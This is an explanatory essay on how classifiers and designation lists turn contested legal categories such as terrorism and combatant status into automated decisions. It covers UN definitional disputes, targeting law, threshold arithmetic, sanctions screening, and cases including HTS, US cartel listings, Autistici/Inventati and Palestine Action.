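# How classifiers encode contested legal categories such as terrorism and combatant status

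## How a legal category becomes a classifier

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories. Some are simple rules that compare a name with a list, and others are statistical models that score each post, traveller or telephone user. Governments and companies use them to decide which videos promote terrorism, which visa applicants have supported it and, in war, which people an army may treat as fighters.

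A person placed in the legal category of terrorist or combatant may lose an online account, a bank balance, entry to a country, liberty or life, depending on the setting. Yet states have negotiated for decades without agreeing on what terrorism means, and military lawyers disagree about who belongs to an armed group. Diplomats can leave such questions open, and sometimes prefer to, but engineers can't because a program has to return an answer for every case. Someone must therefore choose a meaning, find something measurable to represent it, and decide how much doubt to accept.

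### Terrorism without an agreed definition

The closest the United Nations has come to a general definition of terrorism is paragraph 3 of Security Council *Resolution 1566 (2004)*, adopted five weeks after gunmen seized a school in Beslan, Russia. The paragraph condemns criminal acts committed with intent to kill or seriously injure, or hostage-taking, when the purpose is to spread terror, intimidate a population, or force a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it. It states that no political, religious or ethnic consideration can justify such acts. But it covers only acts that are already offences under the existing treaties on terrorism, each of which deals with particular crimes such as hijacking or hostage-taking, so it creates no free-standing crime. Two paragraphs later the Council called on states to finish a comprehensive convention on terrorism,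 which suggests that paragraph 3 had not settled the definition.

All fifteen members voted in favour, but they understood the text differently. The record of the UN Security Council's *5053rd meeting* (2004) opens with Turkey's representative speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a bloc of mostly Muslim-majority states. The bloc had had "serious misgivings" about an earlier draft because of its implications for resistance to foreign occupation. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Algeria and Pakistan had opposed language they believed would make it a crime to fight in a liberation war. After the vote, Russia's representative stressed that no political or religious view could justify terrorist acts. Algeria's representative welcomed the resolution because it avoided confusing terrorism with the right of peoples to resist occupation. The wording is consistent with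 both statements because it covers criminal acts "including against civilians" without specifying whether a guerrilla attack on occupying soldiers is one of them.

The comprehensive convention has stalled on the same point. A committee that the General Assembly set up in 1996 has a draft. According to an unofficial transcript from the advocacy group Human Rights Voices, article 2 of the draft defines the forbidden acts and article 3 sets out what the convention leaves to other branches of law. The consolidated text that the committee's officers issued in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee Established by General Assembly Resolution 51/210* (2013) omits article 3. Written proposals from the negotiations are in an annex.

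The two camps disagree over a few words in the exclusion clause, for which they proposed rival texts in 2002. The text from the coordinator of the talks exempts the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict, a phrase that fits regular soldiers better than guerrillas. The Islamic Conference's text exempts "the parties" to the conflict and adds situations of foreign occupation, so the law of war, rather than the terrorism convention, would govern both a movement fighting an occupier and the army it fights. The coordinator's text also exempts what a state's soldiers do on official duty if other rules of international law govern that conduct. The Islamic Conference's text exempts it only if it is "in conformity with" those rules, which would let a court treat a state's unlawful violence as terrorism.

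Twenty-three years later, the positions had barely changed. In the General Assembly legal committee's debate in October and November 2025, according to the United Nations summary *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, some delegations again wanted to distinguish terrorism from struggles against colonial rule and foreign occupation, and some condemned terrorism led by states. Several thought a treaty conference was premature because states still disagreed about key concepts. The committee's working group met twice, and the committee then recommended, without a vote, that another working group meet the following year. The United Nations page for the next session lists six more meetings on the subject between 5 and 7 October 2026 but no outcome.

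Ben Saul, the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, proposed a narrow model definition of terrorism in January 2026. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) summarises the definition as covering only crimes that intentionally cause death or serious bodily injury, or involve hostage-taking. The perpetrator must intend to terrorise the public or unduly compel a government or international organisation, and must have a political or ideological purpose. The definition excludes mental harm, as well as property damage unless it is a direct means of killing or injuring people. It also exempts impartial humanitarian work, protest that causes no deaths, and conduct in armed conflict that complies with the law of war. Delegations at the Human Rights Council broadly agreed that precision was urgent but disagreed about the content. Algeria's representative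 recalled that others had once called the country's own liberation movement terrorist. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted an exception for people under occupation. Some campaign groups doubted that any definition would help much, because they believed governments use counter-terrorism powers to get around due process however the law is worded.

Security Council resolutions oblige states to legislate against terrorism without defining it. ACHRS's *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (2026), a summary of Saul's report, points out that many have done so in vague and sweeping terms. The definition in Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 differs greatly from Saul's. It includes serious damage to property and serious interference with an electronic system, if the aim is to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.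 In 2013 the UK Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Mohammed Gul, a student who had posted videos that included insurgent attacks on coalition soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. The court held that the Act has no exception for insurgents who attack a state's armed forces. Saul's definition would exempt such an attack if it complied with the law of war. A video of the attack can therefore be terrorist material under the Act but not under Saul's definition, and studying the video more closely cannot determine which definition to apply.

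### Who may be attacked in war

The law of war instead distinguishes combatants from civilians. In a war between states, the members of each side's armed forces are combatants, except for medical and religious staff. The enemy may attack combatants at any time, even when they are asleep, unless they have surrendered, been captured, or been put out of action by wounds. Nearly everyone else is a civilian, and civilians are not lawful targets.

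In a non-international armed conflict, a state fights an armed group, or armed groups fight one another. The treaties give nobody the formal status of combatant in these conflicts. Fighters often wear no uniform and live among the population. An attacker may lawfully target the state's soldiers, members of organised armed groups, and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. These civilians lose their protection only "for such time as" they take part, a limit that also applies in wars between states.

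Nils Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, provides a test for what counts as taking part. The guidance is influential but does not bind states. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) sets out the three conditions an act must meet. It must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, either in a single causal step or as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. And it must be designed to help one party to the conflict at the expense of another.

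Whether a person takes a direct part in hostilities depends mostly on how directly their act causes harm. Someone who plants or detonates a roadside bomb takes a direct part, as does a lookout at an ambush. Someone who smuggles or assembles the bomb's components does not, even though the bomb could not exist without them, and neither does a financier whose money the group needs. The whole crew behind a drone strike takes a direct part, including the radio operators and the people who illuminate the target, because together they carry out one concrete operation. To apply the test, an observer has to know what an act is for and how it connects to a particular attack, so a man seen loading a van at night could fall into either category.

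Deciding who belongs to an armed group is harder, because members lose protection for as long as their membership lasts, not only during each attack. Melzer uses a test called continuous combat function, which counts people as members for targeting purposes only if their lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities, including preparing or commanding operations. Under this test, recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless their role also includes fighting.

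The United States counts a broader group of people as targetable. Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2015, revised in 2023), anyone who belongs to a hostile armed group, formally or functionally, may be attacked, whether or not that person's job is to fight. The manual lists information that may indicate membership, including acting under the group's command and doing work of a kind that soldiers do in a regular army. Other items concern where a person goes: into safe houses or training camps closed to outsiders, along the group's clandestine routes, or to remote places with its members.

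A man who keeps an armed group's accounts and lives in its camp is a civilian under the Red Cross test, though he risks dying in a lawful attack on the fighters around him. On the American view, he may be a target himself. Kenneth Watkin, formerly Canada's top military lawyer, objected in *Opportunity Lost* (2010) that the Red Cross test favours irregular forces, since an enemy may attack a regular army's clerks and cooks but not a guerrilla force's. His complaint about unequal treatment is fair. The Red Cross guidance relies on function because regular armies have enlistment papers and uniforms and most armed groups do not, so a person's function is often the only reliable way to tell a member from a relative, a sympathiser or a shopkeeper who sells to fighters. The choice of test matters a great deal when building a classifier, because data on movements and contacts can reveal association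 with a group far more easily than a person's job within it. The broader the test of membership, the more of the associates found this way will count as correct answers.

Under Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, though nobody has defined "doubt" numerically. The Protocol covers wars between states, and the United States never ratified it. The Red Cross guidance applies the same presumption in every kind of conflict, both to membership in armed forces or groups and to direct participation in hostilities. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. In the 2015 law of war manual, Pentagon lawyers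 denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

### Five choices

Turning a legal category into a working system requires five choices: a definition, a proxy, labels, a score and a threshold. People in different offices often make these choices, and later ones can unintentionally undo earlier ones.

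The definition determines what the system is supposed to find. Suppose a video platform wants to remove terrorist material. Its lawyers could adopt the British statute, a definition like Saul's model, or a rule that anything produced by named organisations is terrorist. A list of names spares the platform from deciding what terrorism is, because somebody else has already decided. Some of the states behind Resolution 1566 also favoured a list. Spain's representative wanted a new list of terrorists to extend the UN's existing sanctions list of people linked to al-Qaida and the Taliban.

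The builders can't read purpose directly from a video or combat function from a telephone record, so they need a proxy, something measurable that tends to go with the category. For the platform, this might be a group's logo, a phrase in the soundtrack, or a hash, a short digital fingerprint that identifies a copy of a known file. For an army, it might be a travel pattern or frequent calls to a known commander. Every proxy includes some cases outside the category and misses some inside it. Journalists also broadcast the logo, and a commander's family may call often, while a careful attacker leaves the logo out.

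Labels are the answers attached to the examples from which a statistical model learns. On the platform, annotators might watch ten thousand videos and mark each as terrorist or not. The model then learns to reproduce their marks, which need not match the lawyers' definition. If annotators who are short of time mark every video with a black flag as terrorist, the model will learn to treat the flag as evidence of terrorism. Annotators also disagree, and a developer who keeps only the majority answer is settling disputed cases by vote. For combatant status, an army may have records of some confirmed members of a group, but it has no list of confirmed non-members. If the developers treat the rest of the population as negative examples, they will mislabel some undiscovered members. The confirmed members will also mostly be the type that earlier methods were good at catching.

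The model computes a score for each new case from the labels and the measurements. The case can be a video or a person, as in Lavender, the Israeli army's system for rating people in Gaza as suspected militants. A score of 0.8 means that the case resembles the positive examples more than most cases do. It means an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the category only if a check has shown that about 80 in every 100 cases with that score belong. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. The check requires true answers for a representative sample of cases, which an army at war seldom has.

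The threshold determines which scores lead to action. When a score is above it, the platform deletes the video, or an officer adds the name to a list. A sensible threshold would reflect the harm that each kind of mistake does, but in practice it can depend on workload. A platform whose moderators can review five thousand videos a day may choose whatever threshold flags five thousand a day.

Some systems don't use a learned model. A program that looks for exact copies of known videos, for example, gives a score of only zero or one. But someone still decided which videos belonged in the collection and what a match should trigger.

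### Errors, disputes and stale records

A complaint that a system got a case wrong can mean quite different things. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described one source of this confusion in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, produce disputes about their proper use that no evidence or argument will end, although every side has respectable reasons. Such a concept carries a value judgement and has several parts that people rank differently. One person calls a country democratic because voters can remove its government, another because its citizens are equal. Each side knows that others use the word differently and uses it partly to dispute their usage.

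Terrorism fits much of Gallie's description. The victims, the method, the motive and the attacker's relation to a state all matter to the concept, and the dispute at the UN is largely about how to rank them. The fit is imperfect because Gallie was writing about terms of praise whose users all look back to a shared model of excellence. Terrorism is a term of blame and has no such model. Combatant status seems to fit even less well, because lawyers agree on most cases, their disagreements over membership are fairly specific, and a treaty could in principle end them.

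Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the problem into computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They pointed out that many systems are supposed to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Social scientists call these things constructs. To measure a construct, a developer has to assume how the data relate to it, for instance that arrests are a good record of crimes. Jacobs and Wallach borrowed checks on such assumptions from the social sciences. One can ask whether the measure covers everything the construct should include, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, whether it also picks up something irrelevant, and what happens to people once an institution starts to use it. For a contested construct, they advise stating which understanding the measure is meant to capture, so that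 critics can challenge the understanding and the measurement separately.

We can apply that separation to a case by holding the definition fixed and asking whether knowing all the facts would change the answer. If a platform deletes a wedding video because its song also appears in a recruitment film, the deletion is an error under any of the competing definitions. If it deletes footage of insurgents bombing an army convoy, a British judge who follows the Gul ruling and a lawyer who follows Saul may still disagree even if both know everything about the footage. Better engineering can reduce errors like the wedding deletion, but in the convoy case it can only apply one side's answer more consistently. The distinction between error and disagreement blurs when an institution stops correcting a mistake. A platform that keeps deleting news reports because they show a logo, and defends the practice,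 has in effect adopted a definition under which showing the logo is enough.

A system can also fail because a once-correct record is out of date, even when everyone accepts the definition. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base, but that a fence had separated them by about 2016. According to Just Security, a preliminary US inquiry reportedly blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officials thought an AI system was an unlikely cause. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

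### Counting errors

Suppose the platform receives a million posts a day and 1,000 of them are terrorist material under its own definition. The base rate, the share of posts that belong in the category, is then 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95 per cent of the terrorist posts and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others.

| | Terrorist under the definition | Not terrorist | Total |
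|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 harmless posts that the system flags are false positives, and the 50 terrorist posts that it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong in the category, 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7 per cent. More than nine in ten flagged posts are harmless because there are 999 harmless posts for every terrorist one, so the 1 per cent of harmless posts that are flagged far outnumber the 95 per cent of terrorist posts that are caught.

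Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. This classifier labels 99.0 per cent of posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9 per cent.

Precision also depends on the mix of posts in the test set. On a test set with equal numbers of terrorist and harmless posts, the same classifier would have a precision of 99 per cent, because it would flag 95 of every 100 terrorist posts and 1 of every 100 harmless ones. A precision figure is therefore almost meaningless without a base rate, and for rare categories, precision on a balanced test set will be much higher than precision in use.

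All these figures depend on how terrorist content is defined. Imagine that the million posts also include 20,000 that praise an armed group without inciting anyone, and that 2,000 of these are among the flagged posts. The platform's definition excludes praise, but a government with a broader law would include it. Under the government's definition, precision would rise from 8.7 to 27 per cent, because 2,000 false positives would count as correct. The share of terrorist posts caught would fall from 95 to 14 per cent, because the 18,000 unflagged posts of praise would count as misses. Both sets of figures would be accurate descriptions of the same system under different definitions.

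### Setting the threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Charles Elkan, 2001) sets out, for machine learning, decision theory's standard answer to how sure an operator should be before acting. Let p be the probability that a case belongs in the category, C_FP the cost of a false positive, and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions are assigned a cost of zero.

If the operator acts, the action is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the operator does nothing, that is a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

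(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the probability threshold for acting is 0.5. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the operator should act even though nine out of ten cases at that probability will be false positives.

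The rule works only if p is a real probability for the population being classified. In the million-post example, a moderator who knows only that the system flagged a post should put p at 8.7 per cent. Deleting the post would then make sense only if missing a terrorist post did more than ten times the harm of a wrongful deletion. A moderator who instead used the 99 per cent from the balanced test set as p would delete the post even with the threshold at 0.9. To raise precision to 90 per cent while still catching 950 terrorist posts, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,500.

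p is the chance that a case meets the definition in use, and it does not measure doubt about the definition itself. An operator can be 99 per cent sure that a man belongs to an armed group under the American definition and still have little idea whether he has a continuous combat function.

Any force that attacks on the basis of scores has a threshold, and the threshold implies how much worse the force considers it to kill a civilian than to let a fighter escape, whether or not anyone wrote that ratio down. An army that attacks at p = 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. At p = 0.9 it treats killing a civilian as nine times worse, and one in ten of the people who just reach the threshold is still a civilian. Many lawyers would refuse to apply this arithmetic to killing, because the presumption of civilian status is a legal duty that an attacker may not discount by undervaluing other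 people's lives. That objection is legally sound, but it doesn't remove the ratio. The treaty leaves the person who decides on the attack to judge whether a one-in-ten chance amounts to "doubt" under Article 50, or to "substantial doubt" in the British reading.

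## Terrorist designation lists

A designation list lets companies screen for terrorism by checking whether names match. An official decides that a group or person meets a legal definition and publishes the name. Banks, airlines and websites then search their own records for that name, using software that contains no definition of terrorism. The government has already supplied the definition and the label, and the name serves as a proxy for meeting the definition. The company running the search chooses only how to score the similarity between names and how high a score counts as a match.

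The entries contain little identifying information. *Specially Designated Nationals List Updates*, a notice from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control of additions to the main US sanctions list, identifies one woman by two spellings of her name, a country, a nationality, a gender and a year of birth. Arabic names have no single spelling in Latin letters, and her surname appears as both Alsagheer and Al-Saghir. A program looking for identical characters would treat the two spellings as different people.

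Screening programs therefore score how similar two names are. One simple method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. Ignoring the hyphen, Alsagheer has nine letters and becomes Alsaghir in two changes, so the spellings are about 78 per cent alike. A bank that had only the first spelling and set its threshold at 80 per cent would miss a customer who used the second. Lowering the threshold to 75 per cent would catch her, but it would also flag more unlisted customers with similar names. If one unlisted customer in a thousand scores above the threshold, a bank with 130,000 customers must clear about 130 false positives.

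OFAC's public search page, *Sanctions List Search*, has a slider for this threshold. OFAC recommends no setting and warns that using the tool does not limit anyone's liability. The US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* restates that OFAC can fine a company that breaks sanctions unintentionally. A missed name may therefore cost a bank far more than delaying an innocent customer. Banca d'Italia (2026) asks payment firms to balance false positives against missed names, but it does not exempt small transfers from screening. Searching only for the published names is not enough, because US sanctions also cover any entity in which listed persons together own half or more.

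### Getting on and off the lists

The UN's main terrorism list covers people and groups associated with al-Qaida or Islamic State. A state proposes a name to a committee of all fifteen Security Council members, and the name is added if no member objects. Association includes financing, recruiting or supplying arms, and a listing does not require a criminal conviction. Every UN member must then freeze the listed party's assets, refuse it arms and, if it is a person, bar entry. A separate resolution, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, obliges states to freeze terrorists' funds but lets each state decide who counts as a terrorist, which is one reason national lists differ so much.

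At first, a listed person could not see the evidence or appeal to anyone independent. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN listed in October 2001, challenged the European Union regulation that froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he had received no evidence against him and had no effective way to contest the freeze. The court claimed to review only the EU's own law, not the Security Council's decisions, but European governments could no longer assume that a law copying names from the UN list would survive a lawsuit.

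The Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaida list, and strengthened the office in 2011. The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is enough information for a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. If there isn't, the name is removed after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. Kadi was removed from the UN list through this process in 2012. The following year, the Court of Justice dismissed the last appeals in his case, holding that at least one of the stated reasons for a listing must have a solid factual basis. However, the Ombudsperson depends on states for secret evidence and has no role in the UN's other sanctions lists.

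One of the two main US terrorism designations is foreign terrorist organization (FTO). The Secretary of State can designate a group after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or has the capability and intent to do so, and that this threatens US nationals or national security. The statute defines national security to include foreign relations and economic interests. A group has 30 days to challenge its designation in a federal appeals court, which can read classified evidence that the group cannot. The judges have declined to review the national security finding because they consider it a political question. The State Department must review each designation at least every five years.

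The other designation, Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT), comes from Executive Order 13224 of September 2001. The State Department or the Treasury can apply it to individuals and groups, whether they carry out attacks or supply services. Listed parties can petition OFAC for removal or sue in federal court, where the government has to show only that its decision was reasonable and supported by the record.

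In Britain, the Home Secretary may ban, or proscribe, an organisation that he or she believes is "concerned in terrorism", which includes promoting or encouraging it. The Terrorism Act's broad definition of terrorism applies. Parliament must approve the ban but cannot amend it. Belonging to a proscribed group, or inviting support for it, can be punished by up to 14 years in prison. The group can ask the Home Secretary to lift the ban and, if refused, appeal to a special tribunal.

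### How American listings reach companies abroad

An FTO listing triggers the material-support law, which makes it a crime to knowingly provide the group with money, training, communications equipment or almost any service. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies, and the law covers some conduct outside the United States. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld the law even as applied to people who wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to pursue its grievances peacefully through international law.

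US sanctions reach beyond the United States because foreign banks that want to handle dollars usually need an account at an American bank. The US can cut off a foreign bank's access to those accounts if it knowingly carries out significant transactions for an SDGT, a penalty called secondary sanctions. Card networks and many internet services are American and must obey OFAC directly. A bank in Ljubljana or Florence may therefore load the US list into its screening software even though its own country's law doesn't require it to.

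*An OFAC Listing Alone Does Not Justify Refusing a Bank Account* (Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a man in Slovenia who was on an OFAC list, although no court had convicted him of the underlying offence and he was not under UN, EU or Slovenian sanctions. In 2022 a bank refused him a basic account, explaining that its system did not allow one. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 11 June 2026 that the bank could treat the American listing as one factor in judging his risk, but could not refuse him for that reason alone. In practice, the ruling requires banks to use human judgement in cases that their software had refused automatically. It protects only consumers, who have a right to a basic account under EU law, and not associations or companies.

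### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of the Nusra Front, al-Qaida's branch in the Syrian civil war. The United States listed Nusra in 2012 and the UN followed in 2013. The group announced a break with al-Qaida in 2016 and took its present name after a merger in 2017. The United States and the UN added the new name to their existing Nusra entries in 2018, since American officials regarded the change as a rebranding.

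In December 2024 HTS led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's interim president the next month. The US revoked the FTO designation in July 2025, citing the announced dissolution of HTS and the new government's promise to fight terrorism. Britain lifted its ban in October, saying it needed to work with Damascus on chemical weapons and Islamic State. In November, the Security Council removed al-Sharaa and his interior minister, but not HTS itself, from the UN list, with China abstaining.

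The massacres on Syria's coast in March 2025 were a reason to hesitate over delisting. UN investigators found that about 1,400 people, mostly civilians, had reportedly died, and that members of the new government's forces had taken part. But a country of more than 20 million people could hardly rebuild while banks treated its rulers as al-Qaida.

The group's status stayed the same between 2016 and 2024 even though the group changed a good deal. The law did not change either, and the removals came once other governments needed to deal with the people they had listed. A filter based on the FTO list would have blocked payments to HTS one day in July 2025 and allowed them the next, while a filter based on the UN list would have kept blocking them. Al-Sharaa addressed the UN General Assembly that September while still under UN sanctions. Changes to the lists also make old matches harder to interpret.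 A 2019 payment to HTS was a true match when the bank stopped it, but a model trained on such records after the removal would learn a classification that the government had since abandoned.

### Drug cartels

In February 2025 the US added eight criminal groups to its Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) list: six Mexican cartels, the Central American gang MS-13 and the Venezuelan prison gang Tren de Aragua (Global Network on Extremism and Technology, *Neither Terrorist nor Criminal*, 2026). Until then, officials had generally separated terrorists, who want political change, from organised criminals, who want money.

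Neither the law nor the cartels had changed much when President Trump returned to office in January and ordered the designations on his first day. He argued that the cartels control territory, infiltrate governments and threaten Americans through violence and drugs. The law's wording left some room for the designations. Its definition of terrorist activity excludes armed attacks carried out merely for personal monetary gain, but that exception does not apply to assassination or to taking hostages to coerce others. Critics replied that the listing stretches the term terrorism to cover violence without a political purpose. They also worried about the victims, since a farmer who pays a cartel protection money, or a migrant who pays its smugglers, is arguably supporting a terrorist organisation. The administration has since invoked the designations to defend lethal strikes on alleged drug boats.

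Many bank filters had blocked several of these groups for years, because OFAC already listed them under its drug-trafficking and organised-crime programmes. For these filters, the new designation mostly changed the programme code beside the name, and with it the legal consequences of a match. The change mattered more to online platforms. A filter restricted to terrorist groups would have ignored a cartel's recruitment video in January but flagged it in March, if it recognised the group.

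Recognising the group is the difficult part because, as GNET points out, a designation identifies the organisation a platform should watch but not what its content looks like. Platforms had also built separate rules and enforcement teams for extremists and criminals, which leaves gaps that groups with features of both can exploit. The analysis recommends relying more on behaviour and the harm content does than on whether the group is listed. That would catch new and unlisted groups sooner, but platforms would lose the list's one technical advantage, which is that it provides an official answer to copy. A display of guns and cash may come from a cartel, a musician or a news report, and the platform would have to decide which.

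### Antifa and an Italian email provider

On 22 September 2025 President Trump signed an order calling antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. The international relations scholar Melinda Haas explains in a Techdirt article that US law has no terrorist designation list for domestic groups. A presidential memorandum three days later named anti-capitalist, anti-Christian and anti-American views as possible indicators of domestic terrorism, which makes political belief a proxy for violence.

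Existing law allowed the US to designate foreign groups. Hallam (2025), in *US to designate Germany's 'Antifa Ost' a terrorist group*, reported that the State Department would list four: Antifa Ost in Germany, an anarchist federation in Italy and two groups in Greece. The department cited attacks on people whom Antifa Ost considered fascists, in Germany between 2018 and 2023 and in Budapest in 2023, and noted that Hungary had already listed the group. The attacks did happen, and a German court had imprisoned a woman it considered the ringleader. But experts whom Makuch quoted in *Anti-Fascist Groups Named as US Terror Threats ‘Barely Exist’, Experts Say* thought the four hardly qualified as groups and posed no active threat to Americans.

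Antifa Ost, which is on the US list, barely exists and has no bank account to freeze. Two German banks gave notice that they would close the accounts of Rote Hilfe, a left-wing legal aid association with about 19,000 members that was not on the list. Left party MPs linked the closures to the listing of Antifa Ost, and a court ordered one of the banks to keep the account open for the time being. The German government replied to the MPs in *Kündigung von Konten politischer Organisationen („Debanking“) sowie Zahlungssouveränität in der Europäischen Union* (2026) that US sanctions have legal effect only within US jurisdiction.

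On 26 August 2026 the US extended its terrorist listings from violent groups to a supplier of services, naming Autistici/Inventati a Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT). The volunteer collective in Tuscany had provided activists with anonymous email, mailing lists and blogs since 2001. According to the US Treasury, it serves only users whose politics it has vetted, including the PKK and violent antifa cells. The Washington Examiner's *How a leftist network used by terrorists operated in plain sight* (2026) supported the listing, citing blogs on which anonymous authors took credit for attacks and called for more. The collective replied that it provides tools for digital self-defence. In its *Press Release* (2026), it added that Italian courts had cleared it whenever prosecutors investigated what its users did.

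Coin Center, an American group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, gave a more careful legal assessment. Some of the apparent users were responsible for firebombings and rail sabotage. Yet hosting their statements looks much like handling information, which Congress has placed outside the president's sanctions power, and the First Amendment protects a good deal of ugly speech. The case for sanctions would be much stronger if administrators had helped choose targets or set up systems for a particular attack, but the public evidence did not settle whether they had.

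The collective's services had changed little and the executive order was 25 years old, but the government's priorities had shifted. Its 2026 counterterrorism strategy ranks violent far-left groups among the three major terrorist threats to the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many security experts consider that focus disproportionate.

By 28 August, days after the listing, the address autistici.org had stopped working and PayPal had blocked the collective's account. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *A single signature by Trump can remove you from the internet* (2026) reported that the collective had received no injunction from American or Italian authorities. The registry for .org addresses is American, but it has not publicly confirmed that it acted on the listing. OFAC's entry names autistici.org as the collective's website. The collective went on publishing from inventati.org,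 another .org address that the entry omits, which is what one would expect if someone had worked from the entry. The entry also gives an email address with "www." mistakenly placed in front of it, so a program looking for exact matches would never find it in a real message.

The collective's bank, Banca Etica, specialises in ethical finance and condemned the listing. In its statement, translated in Riemens (2026), *Statement by Banca Etica regarding the forced closure of the Autistici/Inventati account*, the bank said the account had raised no money-laundering concerns since 2018, but keeping it could bring secondary sanctions that would cut off card payments for its other 130,000 customers and members. In early September the bank told the collective that it would close the account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation*,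 put the loss at roughly 16,000 mailboxes and 10,000 blogs. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, called yielding to such pressure a choice, since the listing has no force in European law. EDRi is right about the law but underrates the threat to a small bank. It also proposed extending the EU statute that forbids compliance with certain US sanctions. This would at least give a bank a legal duty to set against the American one, but it would not protect the bank's card payments.

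### Palestine Action

Britain proscribed Palestine Action in July 2025. The group had broken into arms companies' premises and a military airbase and damaged equipment to protest British support for Israel. Parliament voted on a single order that also covered two violent far-right organisations, so members had to ban all three or none. The statutory definition of terrorism had included serious damage to property since 2000, but the group's targets now included military aircraft, and the government chose to use this part of the definition against a protest movement.

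Three High Court judges ruled in February 2026 that the ban on Palestine Action was unlawful, though it stayed in force while the government appealed. In June the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Its five judges considered the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with freedom of expression, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026). The group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it in early November and put off its decision, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

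Ammori argues that only one per cent of the group's activities could count as terrorist. The government's lawyer told the court that Palestine Action was not a "non-violent protest group", according to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026). Two Jewish organisations warned in The Jewish Chronicle's *‘Less than 1%’ of Palestine Action demos met terror definition* (2026) that lifting the ban would revive a dangerous movement. The two sides are partly counting different things. The Act defines terrorism as a kind of act, but proscription applies to a whole organisation, and no statute specifies what share of a group's acts must qualify. A single bombing would persuade most people that a group was terrorist even if it also held a thousand peaceful meetings. Whether damage to aircraft should count as heavily is a value judgement that cannot be made from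 the percentage alone.

Once the group is on the list, the percentage no longer matters to anyone who deals with it. By November 2026, campaigners had counted about 4,200 arrests for showing support for the group, many of them of elderly people. A filter keyed to the British list would have ignored a post backing the group in June 2025 and flagged the same post a few weeks later. It would have kept flagging such posts through the defeat in February, the victory in June and the hearing in November, because a list cannot show that a designation is under challenge.

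The American listings of 26 August 2026 also included Palestine Action, and the US Treasury cited the British ban among its reasons. If the UK Supreme Court overturns that ban, the American entry will remain until Washington removes it, so a British bank that screens against both lists would still get a match.

### The case for and against lists

The best argument for lists is that they are public. Anyone can look up whether a group is on one, whereas someone a statistical model has scored as suspicious may never find out. Publication also makes the rule predictable. Many of those arrested over Palestine Action sat down in public with placards knowing what offence they were committing, a kind of protest that would be impossible against a secret score. A published decision also has an author who can be made to defend it in court. Kadi won because there was a regulation to annul, and the British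 government has had to defend its ban on Palestine Action before three courts.

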